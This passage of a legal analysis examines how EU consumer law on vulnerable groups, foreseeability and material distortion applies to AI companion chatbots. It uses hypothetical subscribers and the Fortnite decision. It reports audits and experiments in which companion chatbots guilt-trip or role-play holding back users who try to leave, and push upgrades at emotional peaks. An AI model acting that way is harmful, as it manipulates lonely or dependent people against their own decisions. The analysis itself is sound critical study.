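The meaning of "vulnerable" would also affect prices. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains that Article 13 of the proposal would prohibit personalised pricing based on profiling where this is reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. This could apply if a companion company offered discounts to users who were about to leave but charged dependent users the full price. Companies would not have to process additional personal data to find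 out who was vulnerable. A companion company might already be able to tell from its users' conversations who was lonely or dependent, but this would matter under Article 13 only if the law counted those users as vulnerable.

The proposed wording fits B poorly. Dependence could count as a specific circumstance, but B's judgment may be sound. B may know that the subscription is a waste of money, decide to cancel it and be unable to go through with it when the companion objects. Many people with addictions likewise know what they ought to do and fail to do it. A court could interpret "judgment" broadly enough to include self-control, or accept a severe dependence as a disability. If it did neither, B would have a weaker claim to vulnerability under the new wording than under the old one, under which dependence is at least arguably a mental infirmity.

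## Identifiable groups and what the trader could foresee

An authority that fits loneliness or dependence into one of the listed grounds of vulnerability still has to apply the words "clearly identifiable" and "only" in Article 5(3), and decide what the trader could foresee. Duivenvoorde (2013), in *The Protection of Vulnerable Consumers under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive*, warns that the wording could cover practically everything or practically nothing. Almost any advertisement to the general public will mislead somebody, so a generous reading would force traders to make all their advertising foolproof. If courts applied every condition strictly, hardly any practice would qualify.

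Duivenvoorde also found it difficult to think of a practice that Article 5(3) would cover and the targeted-group test would not. One possible example is an AI companion's plea to stay, which every departing user receives but which persuades mostly dependent users.

### To whom the group must be identifiable

Article 5(3) does not specify who must be able to identify the group. One possibility is that outsiders, such as a judge or a competitor, must be able to recognise it. Children and people with dementia would qualify. The word "clearly" supports this reading, and so does legal certainty, because traders could work out in advance whom they had to consider. Lonely adults would be a doubtful case, because people would disagree about how lonely someone must be to belong to the group.

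Alternatively, it may be enough that the trader can identify the group from its own data. If a companion company's software records which users say they have nobody else to talk to, the company could easily list those users, even though a stranger could not recognise them. The trader is also the only person whose knowledge Article 5(3) mentions. If the condition exists to protect traders from liability for groups they could not have noticed, whether the trader can identify the group should matter more than whether a stranger can.

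Relying on data alone is a problem because software can find groups that mean nothing to anyone. It might find 4,000 users who reply quickly, write short sentences and renew after a plea, though nobody knows what else they have in common. Such a group would fail the test anyway unless its members were vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. Duivenvoorde also questions whether vulnerable groups are homogeneous enough to identify. A widower of 68, a student in a new city and a full-time carer may all be lonely and still react differently to a chatbot's plea, so it is hard to say how the group's average member would react.

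One compromise is to separate identifying a group from identifying its members. A pharmacist can explain who counts as diabetic without knowing which customers have diabetes. Article 5(3) requires the group to be identifiable, not its members, so a description that a judge can understand and apply should be enough. "Users who have told the companion they have nobody else to talk to" meets that standard better than "lonely people" does. The company's data would then help show that the group exists and how it behaves, but would not define it.

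### What "only" rules out

In an invented example, 100 lonely users and 100 other users start to cancel, and all of them would leave after a plain confirmation message. If the companion chatbot instead pleads with them not to go, 60 of the lonely users and 15 of the others stay.

On a literal reading, Article 5(3) does not apply, because the plea also changed the behaviour of 15 people outside the group. The court would apply the average-consumer test instead, and the average consumer would presumably cancel, as 85 of the 100 other users did. The company could therefore keep using a plea that stops most lonely users from cancelling, because it also works on a few people who aren't lonely.

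Duivenvoorde gives similar examples: a practice that mainly affects vulnerable older people but also some younger adults, and one that affects both older people and people with a mental infirmity. If "only" meant "exclusively", neither group in the second example would be protected, since each would prevent the other from qualifying. He thinks it unlikely that the Directive should have this effect and observes that most authors do not treat "only" as a separate requirement. On his reading, the word simply indicates that Article 5(3) deals with the vulnerable group and not the average consumer.

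Courts can give "only" a meaning without accepting the literal result, even if a company objects that this reading makes the word redundant. Article 5(3) refers to practices likely to "materially distort" the behaviour only of the group. A distortion must be appreciable to be material, so slight effects on other people do not count. In the example, the typical user outside the group still cancels, so the plea materially distorts only lonely users' behaviour.

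This reading also leaves no gap between the tests. If the plea had kept 80 of the 100 other users, it would probably have met the average-consumer test, and the authority would not have needed Article 5(3). In a middle case, where the plea kept 45 of them, the two sides could reasonably disagree about whether it had affected the average user, and the authority would be wise to argue both tests in the alternative.

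The same approach helps where a plea works on both dependent adults and 15-year-olds. Courts could compare each group with consumers who are not particularly vulnerable, so that the plea's effect on one group would not rule out protection for the other.

### What a companion company can be expected to foresee

The test of what a trader "could reasonably be expected to foresee" is objective. Duivenvoorde paraphrases it as what the trader knows or should have known. An authority has to show that a reasonable company in the same position would have expected the practice to distort the group's behaviour, but it does not need an internal email proposing to exploit lonely subscribers. The company need not have foreseen that B in particular would stay, or which words would persuade B. It therefore cannot rely on a language model's sentences being unpredictable if it could have predicted the pattern.

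How much a trader can foresee depends on what it can find out. According to Wiggin's summary of the 2021 Guidance, the Commission notes that traders may have superior knowledge because they hold aggregated data on consumers' behaviour and continually test their practices. For example, a company that has compared two cancellation messages on 50,000 users can foresee more than a market trader who meets each customer once.

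Chat logs are the richest source of such knowledge. A may have mentioned his wife's death in his first conversation, and B may have written about trying to cut down. Software can count how often users say such things across a million conversations, more than any employee could read. The companion's memory is more concentrated because it holds details the system selected to keep, such as a note that A's evenings have been hardest since his wife died. Replika sells fuller memory as a benefit of its paid plan, and a company that advertises how much its companion remembers will struggle to argue that it could not have known what users told it.

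Usage peaks are weaker evidence, because someone who chats at two in the morning may be lonely but may also work nights or have a new baby. A company can tell that some of its users are in distress from safety classifiers, programs that flag messages about topics such as self-harm. However, a user in crisis may not find it hard to cancel, and many dependent users never write anything that a classifier would flag.

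Complaints can help show what a company could foresee, because they may connect a chatbot feature with a user's decision. If 200 people write that they tried to cancel but felt too guilty to go through with it, the company knows what its chatbot does and how that affects users' decisions. Even a company with no data of its own can learn from published research. De Freitas and his colleagues reported that emotional farewell messages prolong conversations, so a company that uses such messages can hardly claim to be surprised by that effect. It could still argue that a general finding about users did not show that lonely users would react more strongly.

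What a trader could foresee also depends on when the practice occurs. A start-up may have no reason in its first week to expect that its chatbot will plead with users, but after six months of complaints it should expect this to happen again.

### The Fortnite decision

The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) dealt with foreseeability in a case against Epic Games, the company behind the online game *Fortnite*. The game is free to download, and players can buy outfits and other decorative items in its Item Shop. ACM's *Decision of the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets* (2023), announced in 2024, assessed the shop from the perspective of children under 18.

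ACM found Epic's argument that it did not focus specifically on children implausible, mainly because of the game itself. *Fortnite* has a cartoon style and shows no blood, and its characters perform dances that are popular with children. It had a European age rating of 12, and Epic had licensed toys and school supplies. A survey found that 27% of Dutch children played it in 2021. Epic had also built in parental controls for playing time and chat, which ACM treated as a sign that the company knew children were playing. Their presence was foreseeable even without exact figures for the number of child players.

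ACM then considered why the shop's design affected children in particular. The shop's countdown timers ran for 24 hours and restarted at midnight. A child who played after school might see an item only a few hours before bedtime and would have to decide within that session whether to buy it. ACM also cited research finding that children are more impulsive than adults and need longer to process information.

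The decision fits the flexible reading of "only". ACM found it sufficient that children were particularly susceptible to the timers, without asking whether the timers influenced them exclusively. Some of the research it cited found that scarcity encourages impulse purchases among consumers generally. The 27% figure is also the share of children who played, not the share of players who were children, so a vulnerable group apparently need not make up most of a product's users.

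The decision is less helpful on other points. ACM concluded that Epic either had aimed the game at children or could foresee their susceptibility, so it did not have to choose between the two group tests. The fines, totalling €1,125,000, were for false time limits and for directly urging children to buy, both blacklisted practices. Only the third violation, an unclear offer under time pressure, came under the general clause, where the choice of benchmark matters. ACM did not fine Epic for that violation but ordered it to change the shop.

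ACM rejected Epic's objection to the decision, and Epic went to court. According to ACM's *Ruling of the District Court of Rotterdam* (2026), the court ruled on 14 January 2026 in ACM's favour on every point and agreed that ACM was right to take the perspective of under-18s. Epic had not contested the finding on misleading timers or the amount of the fines. Either side could still appeal to the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for such cases.

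The blog post *Dutch court upholds Fortnite fine for UCPD violations* (2026) adds that the court did not require proof that the design had influenced children. ACM only had to make the effect sufficiently plausible. The evidence included research showing that 37% of the children who played made purchases in the game and that many regretted them. Epic also complained that ACM had failed to distinguish young children from older teenagers. The court thought this might affect the size of a fine but not whether there had been an infringement, so it did not examine the distinction in detail. A companion company might raise the same argument about C, who is 15.

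### Why lonely adults are harder to identify

Anyone who looked at *Fortnite* or visited a toy shop could see almost everything that ACM relied on. Loneliness has no equivalent of an age rating. A patient, affectionate chatbot may attract lonely people, couples who enjoy role-play and people practising a language, so its design does not reveal which adults use it. Age is also a fixed fact with a legal boundary at 18, whereas loneliness varies in degree, may pass within months, and many adults hide it.

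For companion chatbots, the nearest equivalents to the cartoon style and toys in the Epic case are advertising copy and sign-up questions, which an authority might also use to prove targeting. These may show that a company expects isolated users, but not that such users are more likely to give in to its cancellation message. In the Epic case, ACM could cite general research on children's impulsiveness, and an authority would need comparable evidence about lonely adults and companion chatbots.

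Epic knew which items a child had bought but probably little about the child's evenings, whereas a companion company may have transcripts of its users' evening conversations. ACM's reasoning about bedtimes could then apply to companion chatbots. If the logs show that many users talk to the companion late at night because nobody else is awake, the company can foresee that a sad message at that hour will affect them more than it would affect someone at work. An authority would still need a way to obtain those logs.

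An adults-only rating also makes C harder to foresee, but C may still be foreseeable. A company may reasonably expect few 15-year-old users at first. If thousands of users then mention homework and school uniforms, it should expect more 15-year-olds, whatever the rating.

### A company that chooses not to look

The test in Article 5(3) is what a reasonable company would have realised, not what the company actually knew. Suppose a company keeps every conversation but never analyses how its cancellation message affects different users, and truthfully tells the authority that it has no idea whether lonely people stay more often. That ignorance would not be a good defence, because a company that designs a message to appeal to users' feelings can be expected to consider whose feelings it will affect most. It could have read its complaints and the published research without opening any private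 conversations.

The defence is stronger if the company cannot read users' conversations, for example because it stores them only on users' own devices or encrypts them so that its staff have no access. These are good ways of protecting privacy and should not be treated as evidence of carelessness. But the company could still foresee an effect on a group, because it would receive complaints, know what it had advertised, and be able to survey volunteers anonymously.

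Companies may conclude that taking precautions exposes them to liability. ACM used Epic's parental controls as evidence against it, and an authority might likewise use a companion chatbot's distress classifier to show that the company knew about vulnerable users. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a client not to install one. Under an objective standard, that advice would help the client little, since an authority could argue that a reasonable company would have noticed the distressed users anyway. Courts could further reduce the incentive to avoid safeguards by giving companies credit for acting on what their safeguards reveal.

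The foreseeability standard has limits. "Reasonably" excludes effects that look obvious only afterwards, and a company with five employees cannot study its users as thoroughly as a large one can. If a chatbot learned to exploit a habit that no researcher had described and no user had complained about, the company might have a defence until the pattern became visible.

### The privacy objection

CIPL's *The DFA Vulnerability Paradox* (May 2026), published before the Digital Fairness Act proposal, argues that a broad concept of vulnerability would lead companies to collect more sensitive data. People's health, finances and circumstances change, so a company trying not to exploit vulnerable customers might feel that it had to keep inferring who they were. It might also avoid privacy-enhancing technologies, which would limit its ability to check. CCIA reports similar concerns from a discussion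 it held in Brussels in September 2026. Participants thought that identifying vulnerable people could conflict with data minimisation, the principle that organisations should process no more personal data than they need.

The objection is serious for companions. Data protection law prohibits processing health information, with some exceptions, and CIPL points out that the Court of Justice has extended this protection to data from which someone could infer such information. A loneliness score might reveal depression. A company that scored all its users to protect the lonely ones would also have a list of people it could target with sales.

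Under Article 5(3), a company has to foresee an effect on a group, which it can do from research, complaints and anonymous surveys. It does not have to find out which of its users are lonely. It could also respond without identifying anyone, by giving every departing user a plain confirmation and no longer using confided information in cancellation messages. These changes would benefit A, B and C.

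People who otherwise disagree support this reply. CIPL itself recommends defining unfair conduct more precisely, including "exploitative engagement loops", rather than creating a new category of vulnerable people. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, criticises the proposal for leaving too much responsibility with users. Safeguards switched on by default would reduce that problem.

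Applying a safeguard to everyone can harm users who value the feature it restricts. Busch and colleagues warn that badly designed rules on addictive features could take benefits away from people who use them responsibly. Overly intrusive rules might also drive vulnerable users to evade them or move to less safe, unregulated services. Few users would object to losing a guilt-inducing cancellation message, but many would miss the companion's memory. A might leave for a less scrupulous app if his companion could no longer remember his wife's name. Universal defaults are therefore a good way to deal with obstacles to leaving, but a much less complete solution for the features that make companions worth paying for.

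### "Reasonable certainty" in the Digital Fairness Act proposal

The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reports that the proposed Article 5(3) would add grounds of vulnerability, but it reports no change to the three conditions discussed here. Articles 12 and 13, on personalised advertising and pricing, depend on a different kind of knowledge.

| | Article 5(3) of the Directive | Article 12 of the proposal | Article 13 of the proposal |
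|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Any commercial practice | Advertising based on profiling | Personalised pricing based on profiling that is reasonably likely to cause harm |
| Whom the trader must know about | A vulnerable group | An individual minor; no such knowledge needed if the trader uses special categories of data | An individual who is a minor or vulnerable |
| Standard | Could reasonably be expected to foresee | Knows with reasonable certainty | Knows with reasonable certainty |
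| Duty to process more data to find out | None stated | Expressly none | Expressly none |

The phrase "reasonable certainty" comes from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries. As Osborne Clarke explains, Article 28(2) bans online platforms from showing advertising based on profiling when they are aware with reasonable certainty that the recipient is a minor. Busch and colleagues recommended the same threshold for minors in the new law. The proposal would extend it to traders that are not platforms and, for pricing, to vulnerable adults.

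Reasonable certainty requires more than suspicion but presumably less than proof of identity. The company has strong grounds for certainty if C tells the companion "I turned 15 last week" and talks about school every day, but not if C has only used teenage slang. The company need not process additional data, so it would not have to ask C for a passport or run new software over old conversations to estimate C's age. For this reason, the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes the two prohibitions as narrower than the headlines suggest. It also notes that the Commission has left age checks to the KIDS Act.

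The word "additional" still leaves room for argument about data that the company already uses. Suppose no employee has read C's messages, but the companion has stored C's age and offers help with homework. The company could say that it did not know C's age. An authority could answer that the company's system had already processed the information and acted on it, so using it to switch off profiled advertising would require no new investigation. The authority's view seems better, because a company that uses a fact to make its product more appealing should not be able to deny knowing it when that knowledge would create a legal duty.

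Vulnerable adults are a harder case under Article 13. A pricing system may predict that B will renew without a discount, but B might do so out of dependence, satisfaction or forgetfulness. The company could therefore predict the renewal without knowing that B is vulnerable, and it would have no duty to find out why B renews. A company that never checks whether its users are vulnerable has a weak defence under Article 5(3) but would have a much stronger one under Article 13. An authority might do better to challenge the pricing scheme under the general clause, where it would have to show only that the company should have foreseen the effect on dependent users as a group.

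## Evidence that companion designs change what users do

A company can foresee that a practice will distort a group's behaviour only if the practice is likely to do so. Researchers have audited companion apps, tested farewell messages on several thousand people and surveyed users a year apart. Most measured conversation, attachment or mood, whereas the Directive concerns decisions about a product. A finding's usefulness to an authority therefore depends on which part of the legal definition it supports.

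### The three parts of material distortion

Article 2(e) defines material distortion in three parts: an "appreciably" impaired ability to make an informed decision, a transactional decision the consumer would not otherwise have taken, and a causal link between the two ("thereby causing").

Suppose a user tries to cancel, and the companion company offers them three months at half price. If they stay, the offer has changed their decision, but they fully understood it. Suppose the company instead sends a plea that upsets the user too much to think about the price. If they cancel anyway, the plea has impaired their ability to decide but hasn't changed their decision. If they stay only because a friend has just paid for another year, the plea didn't cause them to stay.

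The word "appreciably" describes the impairment and not the sum at stake, so a decision about a single 20-euro renewal can qualify.

A practice need only be likely to distort consumers' behaviour, so an authority can rely on a forecast and does not have to find a subscriber who stayed because of a plea. Since *Compass Banca* requires proof about the specific situation, experiments on other people can support that forecast only if their messages and circumstances are close enough to the company's. The forecast must also concern the right type of consumer. A study of the general public is evidence about the average consumer but may reveal little about the average lonely or dependent user.

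### Messages and offers in commercial apps

Chatbots in several popular apps try to keep users from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) audited six apps. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. Two people classified the replies.

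The coders judged 59% of PolyBuzz's replies manipulative, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's. The average for these five apps was 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app, produced no manipulative replies. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, and the second most common was to hint that leaving would hurt the chatbot. In about one in eight manipulative replies, the chatbot role-played holding the user back or refused permission to leave.

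These replies came after only four exchanges, so they cannot have depended on a long relationship. The audit is good evidence that the practice is part of how some of these products normally behave. It is not evidence for any element of material distortion, because the departing "user" was software and had no decision that could be distorted.

That user was not cancelling a subscription either. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026) came closer to that situation. In November 2025 the researchers selected five widely used companion apps, and a researcher went through each one from sign-up to buying and cancelling a subscription. During the tests, the researchers told the companions that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character replied, "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". Replika's asked what was making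 the user want to cancel, and Linky's asked why the user would do that. HiWaifu's character walked away after a slightly guilt-inducing message, while Paradot sent a picture of its character with a blank expression. One reply per app is not enough to estimate how often companions respond in these ways, but Nomi's reply is very close to the hypothetical companion's cancellation message.

Rauh and colleagues also recorded 87 instances in which the apps hid, delayed or misstated information, and 100 in which they skewed the user's choices. More than half of those 100 involved lopsided presentation, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X". When a user tapped to see the memories that Paradot was supposedly creating, the app showed a subscription offer first. Four of the five apps gave unclear information about how to unsubscribe.

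These findings support the first part of the definition, because someone who cannot find out what a plan includes or how to leave it will struggle to make an informed decision. The researchers did not test how users reacted, so they have no evidence that any user decided differently. Some of their classifications are also debatable, and the annotators disagreed about when ordinary marketing became manipulative.

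A May 2026 report from Sciences Po's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC adds evidence about when companies make their offers. The two groups played three invented vulnerable users for six weeks, in sessions of about half an hour. "Mark" wanted a girlfriend-like companion and used Replika, "Maya" discussed an abusive relationship with a therapist character on Character.AI, and "Anna", a minor, used Snapchat's My AI. Replika increasingly prompted Mark to subscribe when the conversation was most emotional or sexual, and kept selfies and "secret messages" behind a paywall. Character.AI sent emails and follow-up messages when Maya had been inactive. My AI did not push its premium plan when Anna seemed vulnerable.

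An upgrade offer at an emotional peak invites a purchase, so Mark's experience bears more directly on a transactional decision than the farewell audit does. It supports an argument that the timing impairs judgment, but no real customer received the offer or paid. The testers also tried each persona on only one app, so they could not tell whether Replika would have interrupted a cheerful, sceptical user at the same moments. The app might show its offer whenever anyone asks for a selfie, lonely or not.

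### What people did after a plea

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies change behaviour. They had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to Jessie, a companion they had built on GPT-4, and then send one of three goodbyes. Jessie answered with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies modelled on the audit, chosen at random. Participants could then leave or continue chatting for up to ten minutes.

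| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Further messages, average | Further time, average |
|---|---|---|
| Polite farewell | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| The user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Jessie exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
| Jessie demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Jessie grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Jessie has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

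Every manipulative reply kept people chatting significantly longer than the polite one. The researchers assigned the replies at random, so they can attribute the difference to the replies. This is strong evidence that the wording of a farewell affects behaviour, but the effect was about another minute of chatting. Nobody in the experiment bought or renewed anything, so it supports the second part of the definition only if continued use counts as a transactional decision.

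The participants' reasons for staying bear on whether the replies impaired their ability to decide. In questionnaires, curiosity and anger helped explain the longer conversations, but enjoyment and guilt did not. The hint that Jessie had something more to say made people curious, while the more forceful replies annoyed some into writing back. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people kept typing. Three-quarters of these people repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% answered politely, some reassuring the chatbot.

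Someone who keeps reassuring a chatbot while trying to leave is plausibly under pressure. But these people still knew what they wanted and said so, which makes it harder to argue that the chatbot's reply appreciably impaired their ability to decide. A company might also compare Jessie's hint to a television cliffhanger. That comparison is weaker if the chatbot has nothing particular to add, because the hint then gives the user a false reason to stay.

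In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. An authority could use this result under the average-consumer test, since five minutes was enough. The result is less helpful under Article 5(3), because a tactic that works on ordinary adults does not distort "only" a vulnerable group's behaviour. The experiment did not compare lonely people with others. Fifteen minutes of conversation is also very different from B's months of daily use, and the researchers accept that guilt might matter more in a longer relationship.

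Their last experiment came closest to measuring a decision about the product. They showed 1,137 people a short exchange with an imaginary companion app and asked, on a 100-point scale, how inclined they would be to stop using it. The average was 46 after a neutral goodbye, 70 when the chatbot said it existed only for the user, and 74 when it pretended to hold the user back. So the needy replies that had prolonged conversations also made people more inclined to abandon the app. A company could fairly argue that a plea like the one B received would drive average customers away. But these participants had no attachment to the companion and no subscription to cancel, so their answers are weak evidence about B. When the chatbot hinted that it had something left to say, the average was 43, no worse than after the neutral goodbye, so a company could use such hints to prolong conversations at little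 apparent risk.

### Warm design and the wish for more

B became dependent through months of ordinary conversation rather than a single message such as a plea. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest experiment on that process. The researchers adjusted a language model's internal workings to vary how "relationship-seeking" it was, meaning how inclined it was to simulate emotion, claim experiences of its own and show interest in the user. They then had 2,028 British adults talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They chose at random how relationship-seeking each person's model was, whether the conversations were emotional or political, and whether the model remembered earlier ones.

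In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But people with warmer versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and by the end of the month their wish for future AI companionship was also about 6 points stronger. The warmer versions had no discernible effect on their emotional or social health.

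Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between liking something and wanting it. In their sample, 23% of people came to want the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people who talked to a warmer model instead of a colder one, one additional person developed this pattern. When the conversations were also emotional, it was one additional person for every 11.

This is good evidence that design can begin to create a dependence like B's in people who did not already have it. It partly supports the first part of the definition, because a person who wants more of something they enjoy less may find it hard to judge whether it is worth paying for. However, the researchers measured participants' wish for future companionship, not their purchases. They also varied the companion's manner throughout the month, so an authority relying on their results would have to challenge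 the companion's general warmth, a much broader target than a cancellation message.

Memory had little effect on most outcomes, although participants clearly noticed it. This is a reason to doubt that a personalised model is always more powerful. The experiment did not test what would happen if a company used information a user had confided over a year to compose a plea.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, found less cause for concern with a real product. They randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days, and 155 finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a follow-up four weeks later found the word games more habit-forming than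 the companion.

A company could cite this trial against the claim that companions are addictive in themselves. The evidence is limited because only 78 people completed the Replika part and the researchers had asked them not to disclose sensitive information. A uses his companion very differently, talking to it about his late wife.

The trial also raises doubt about whether an authority should define a vulnerable group by loneliness. People who wanted someone to talk to attributed more human qualities to Replika, but people who were lonelier at the start did not. Those who saw it as more human reported greater effects on their relationships, mostly positive. If the same pattern holds for cancellation messages, which nobody in the trial received, a current need for company might predict users' reactions better than loneliness does.

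### Evidence that companions relieve loneliness

Some experiments have found a clear benefit. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) asked people to spend 15 minutes with a chatbot, with another person, on YouTube or doing nothing, and measured their loneliness before and after.

| Activity | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 33.5 | 26.8 |
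| Talking to a person | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot reduced loneliness by about as much as the human conversation. The change in loneliness after watching YouTube was not statistically significant. The researchers excluded about half of the 601 people they recruited, mostly for misunderstanding a question about the survey. The results held when they included those people, but the groups were small, with 54 people in the chatbot group and 46 in the human one.

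De Freitas and colleagues followed this with a week-long study, in which 314 people completed daily 15-minute conversations with a GPT-4 companion and 362 others only reported how lonely they felt. Loneliness fell consistently in the companion group. Because 23% of that group dropped out, against 14% of the comparison group, the researchers ran additional checks for bias. In a further experiment, they found that the benefit came especially from feeling heard. People also tended to underestimate how much the chatbot would help them.

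This evidence mainly helps companies on the first part of the legal definition. If talking to the companion makes A less lonely, he may renew because he knows from experience that it works, which leaves his ability to make an informed decision intact. A company could even argue that people who cancel tend to undervalue what they are giving up. But an authority can accept all of this and still object to the plea at cancellation, because its message about A's wife may impair his judgment even if his evening conversations do him good. The researchers measured how people felt after conversations and did not test obstacles to ending a subscription, so their results cannot justify such obstacles.

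### Heavy use, loneliness and dependence

Longer studies have produced less favourable results, although they can rarely establish causation. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, along with personal, impersonal or open-ended topics. A related paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), reports that the team registered its questions in advance and paid each participant $100.

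People who spent longer with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so something else, such as a breakup in the second week, could have made a user both lonelier and more inclined to talk to the chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but this is equally hard to interpret because the trial had no group without a chatbot.

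The researchers assigned the voices at random, and participants with the engaging voice talked for about 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for those using text. This is evidence that a design choice can lengthen use. But for a given amount of use, people with the engaging voice were less dependent than those using text, though this advantage faded among heavier users. People with personal topics were also slightly less dependent than those who talked about whatever they liked. An authority could therefore use the trial to show that design affects continued use, but not that a warmer or more intimate chatbot always creates dependence. Dependence scores after the first week were low, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, which means few participants can have resembled B.

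*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 people who had already chosen to use Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Users who kept up more intensive or personal engagement tended to have lower well-being, and this was mainly associated with spending less time with other people in person. The associations were small. The researchers measured in-person contact and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so they cannot tell which changed first.

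Their figures on who kept using Character.AI are more directly relevant to retention. Of the 439 people who answered the second survey, 108 had stopped. Those who had used it most intensively at the start were more likely to have continued, but people who came mainly for companionship were no more likely to stay than other users, and neither were those who had disclosed more about themselves. This counts somewhat against the assumption that people seeking a companion are the least likely to leave. The figures measure continued use, which may have been free, and cannot establish that any design caused people to stay.

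*Self-Expansion Through AI* (November 2026) may help explain why the findings point in different directions. It reports that companions can relieve momentary loneliness and may be particularly useful to isolated people, but that heavy, emotionally dependent use can displace human contact and make loneliness worse, particularly for people with little human support. The people most likely to benefit may therefore be among those most at risk. An authority that showed only that a subscriber was lonely would not show that the companion was bad for them, let alone that their decision to renew was distorted.

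### A plea sent to 10,000 subscribers

None of these researchers measured whether a plea makes people renew a paid subscription, but a company could. In an invented example, a company has 10,000 subscribers, of whom 1,000 are lonely, according to what they told the companion before anyone tried to cancel. If departing users receive a plain confirmation, 70% of the lonely subscribers and 80% of the others renew. If they receive a plea instead, 85% of the lonely subscribers renew, and the rate for the others stays at 80%.

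| | Lonely subscribers | Other subscribers | All subscribers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Renew with a plain confirmation | 700 (70%) | 7,200 (80%) | 7,900 (79%) |
| Renew with a plea | 850 (85%) | 7,200 (80%) | 8,050 (80.5%) |

The plea produces 150 additional renewals, all among lonely subscribers, worth 3,000 euros a month at 20 euros each. Because lonely people make up only a tenth of subscribers, a 15-percentage-point increase in their renewal rate raises the overall rate by just 1.5 points.

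The company could easily overlook the effect. Suppose it tests the plea by randomly giving it to half of each group. Overall, 4,025 of the 5,000 subscribers with the plea renew, compared with 3,950 of the 5,000 without it, a difference that could be due to chance by the usual statistical standard. Among lonely subscribers, 425 of 500 renew with the plea and 350 of 500 without it, a difference that chance would almost never produce. The company could truthfully report that its test found no significant effect on renewals, even though the plea had a large effect on lonely subscribers.

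If users were randomly assigned, these figures would be stronger evidence than any of the published studies. They would show that the plea caused more lonely people to renew, which is a transactional decision. The unchanged rate among other subscribers would also help the authority meet the "only" requirement in Article 5(3), even if it is read literally.

The figures would not prove that the plea impaired anyone's ability to decide, because a half-price offer that appealed mostly to lonely people could produce the same results. To show impairment, the authority would need other evidence, such as the wording of the message and what subscribers did next. If most of the 150 cancelled within two months and said they had felt too guilty to leave the first time, impairment would be plausible. If most happily stayed for another year, the company could argue that the message had reminded them of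 something they valued.

The court also cannot identify the average lonely subscriber from these figures. Assuming the plea drives nobody away, 70 in every 100 lonely subscribers renew with or without it, 15 leave either way, and 15 renew only because of it. If the court counts all 100, the plea doesn't change the typical lonely subscriber's decision, but if it counts only the 30 who would otherwise leave, the plea changes the decision of half of them.

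The judge has to decide how a lonely person trying to cancel would typically react to the plea. The figures are evidence, but the test under recital 18 is not statistical, so neither 15% nor 50% would automatically settle the question. An authority without the figures could still rely on the wording of the message, published experiments and users' complaints.

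## Professional diligence and the line between comfort and exploitation

An authority that proves a chatbot's plea keeps the average lonely subscriber paying has met only one of the general clause's two conditions. Under Article 5(2)(a), it must also show that the company fell short of professional diligence. Without that condition, a company could break the law just by selling something that a vulnerable group finds hard to resist. A toyshop owner may put a train set in the window even knowing that some six-year-olds will beg for it.

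The professional diligence condition applies only under the general clause. In *CHS Tour Services* (C-435/11, 2013), an Austrian travel agency told customers that they could book certain hotels only through its brochure. The hotels had agreed to this but broke the agreement. The Court of Justice held that a misleading practice is unfair whether or not the trader was diligent, so the agency's care was no defence. The same reasoning should extend to aggressive practices, which may include pressure on a user who is trying to leave. Diligence therefore matters most for conduct like the goodnight plea, which may contain no false statement and may be too mild to count as aggressive.

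### Where a court would find the standard

Article 2(h) defines professional diligence as the skill and care expected of a trader, measured against honest market practice, the general principle of good faith in the trader's field, or both. The standard is objective, so a company cannot lower it by being careless.

The Court of Justice applied the definition in *Deroo-Blanquart* (C-310/15) in 2016. A French buyer of a Sony laptop wanted a refund for the pre-installed software, which he did not intend to use. Sony offered only to take back the whole computer and refund the full price of 549 euros. The Court indicated that a trader who did this could meet the standard, because many buyers wanted a computer that was ready to use, Sony had told them about the software beforehand, and a buyer who objected could cancel the sale. It left the final assessment to the French judges.

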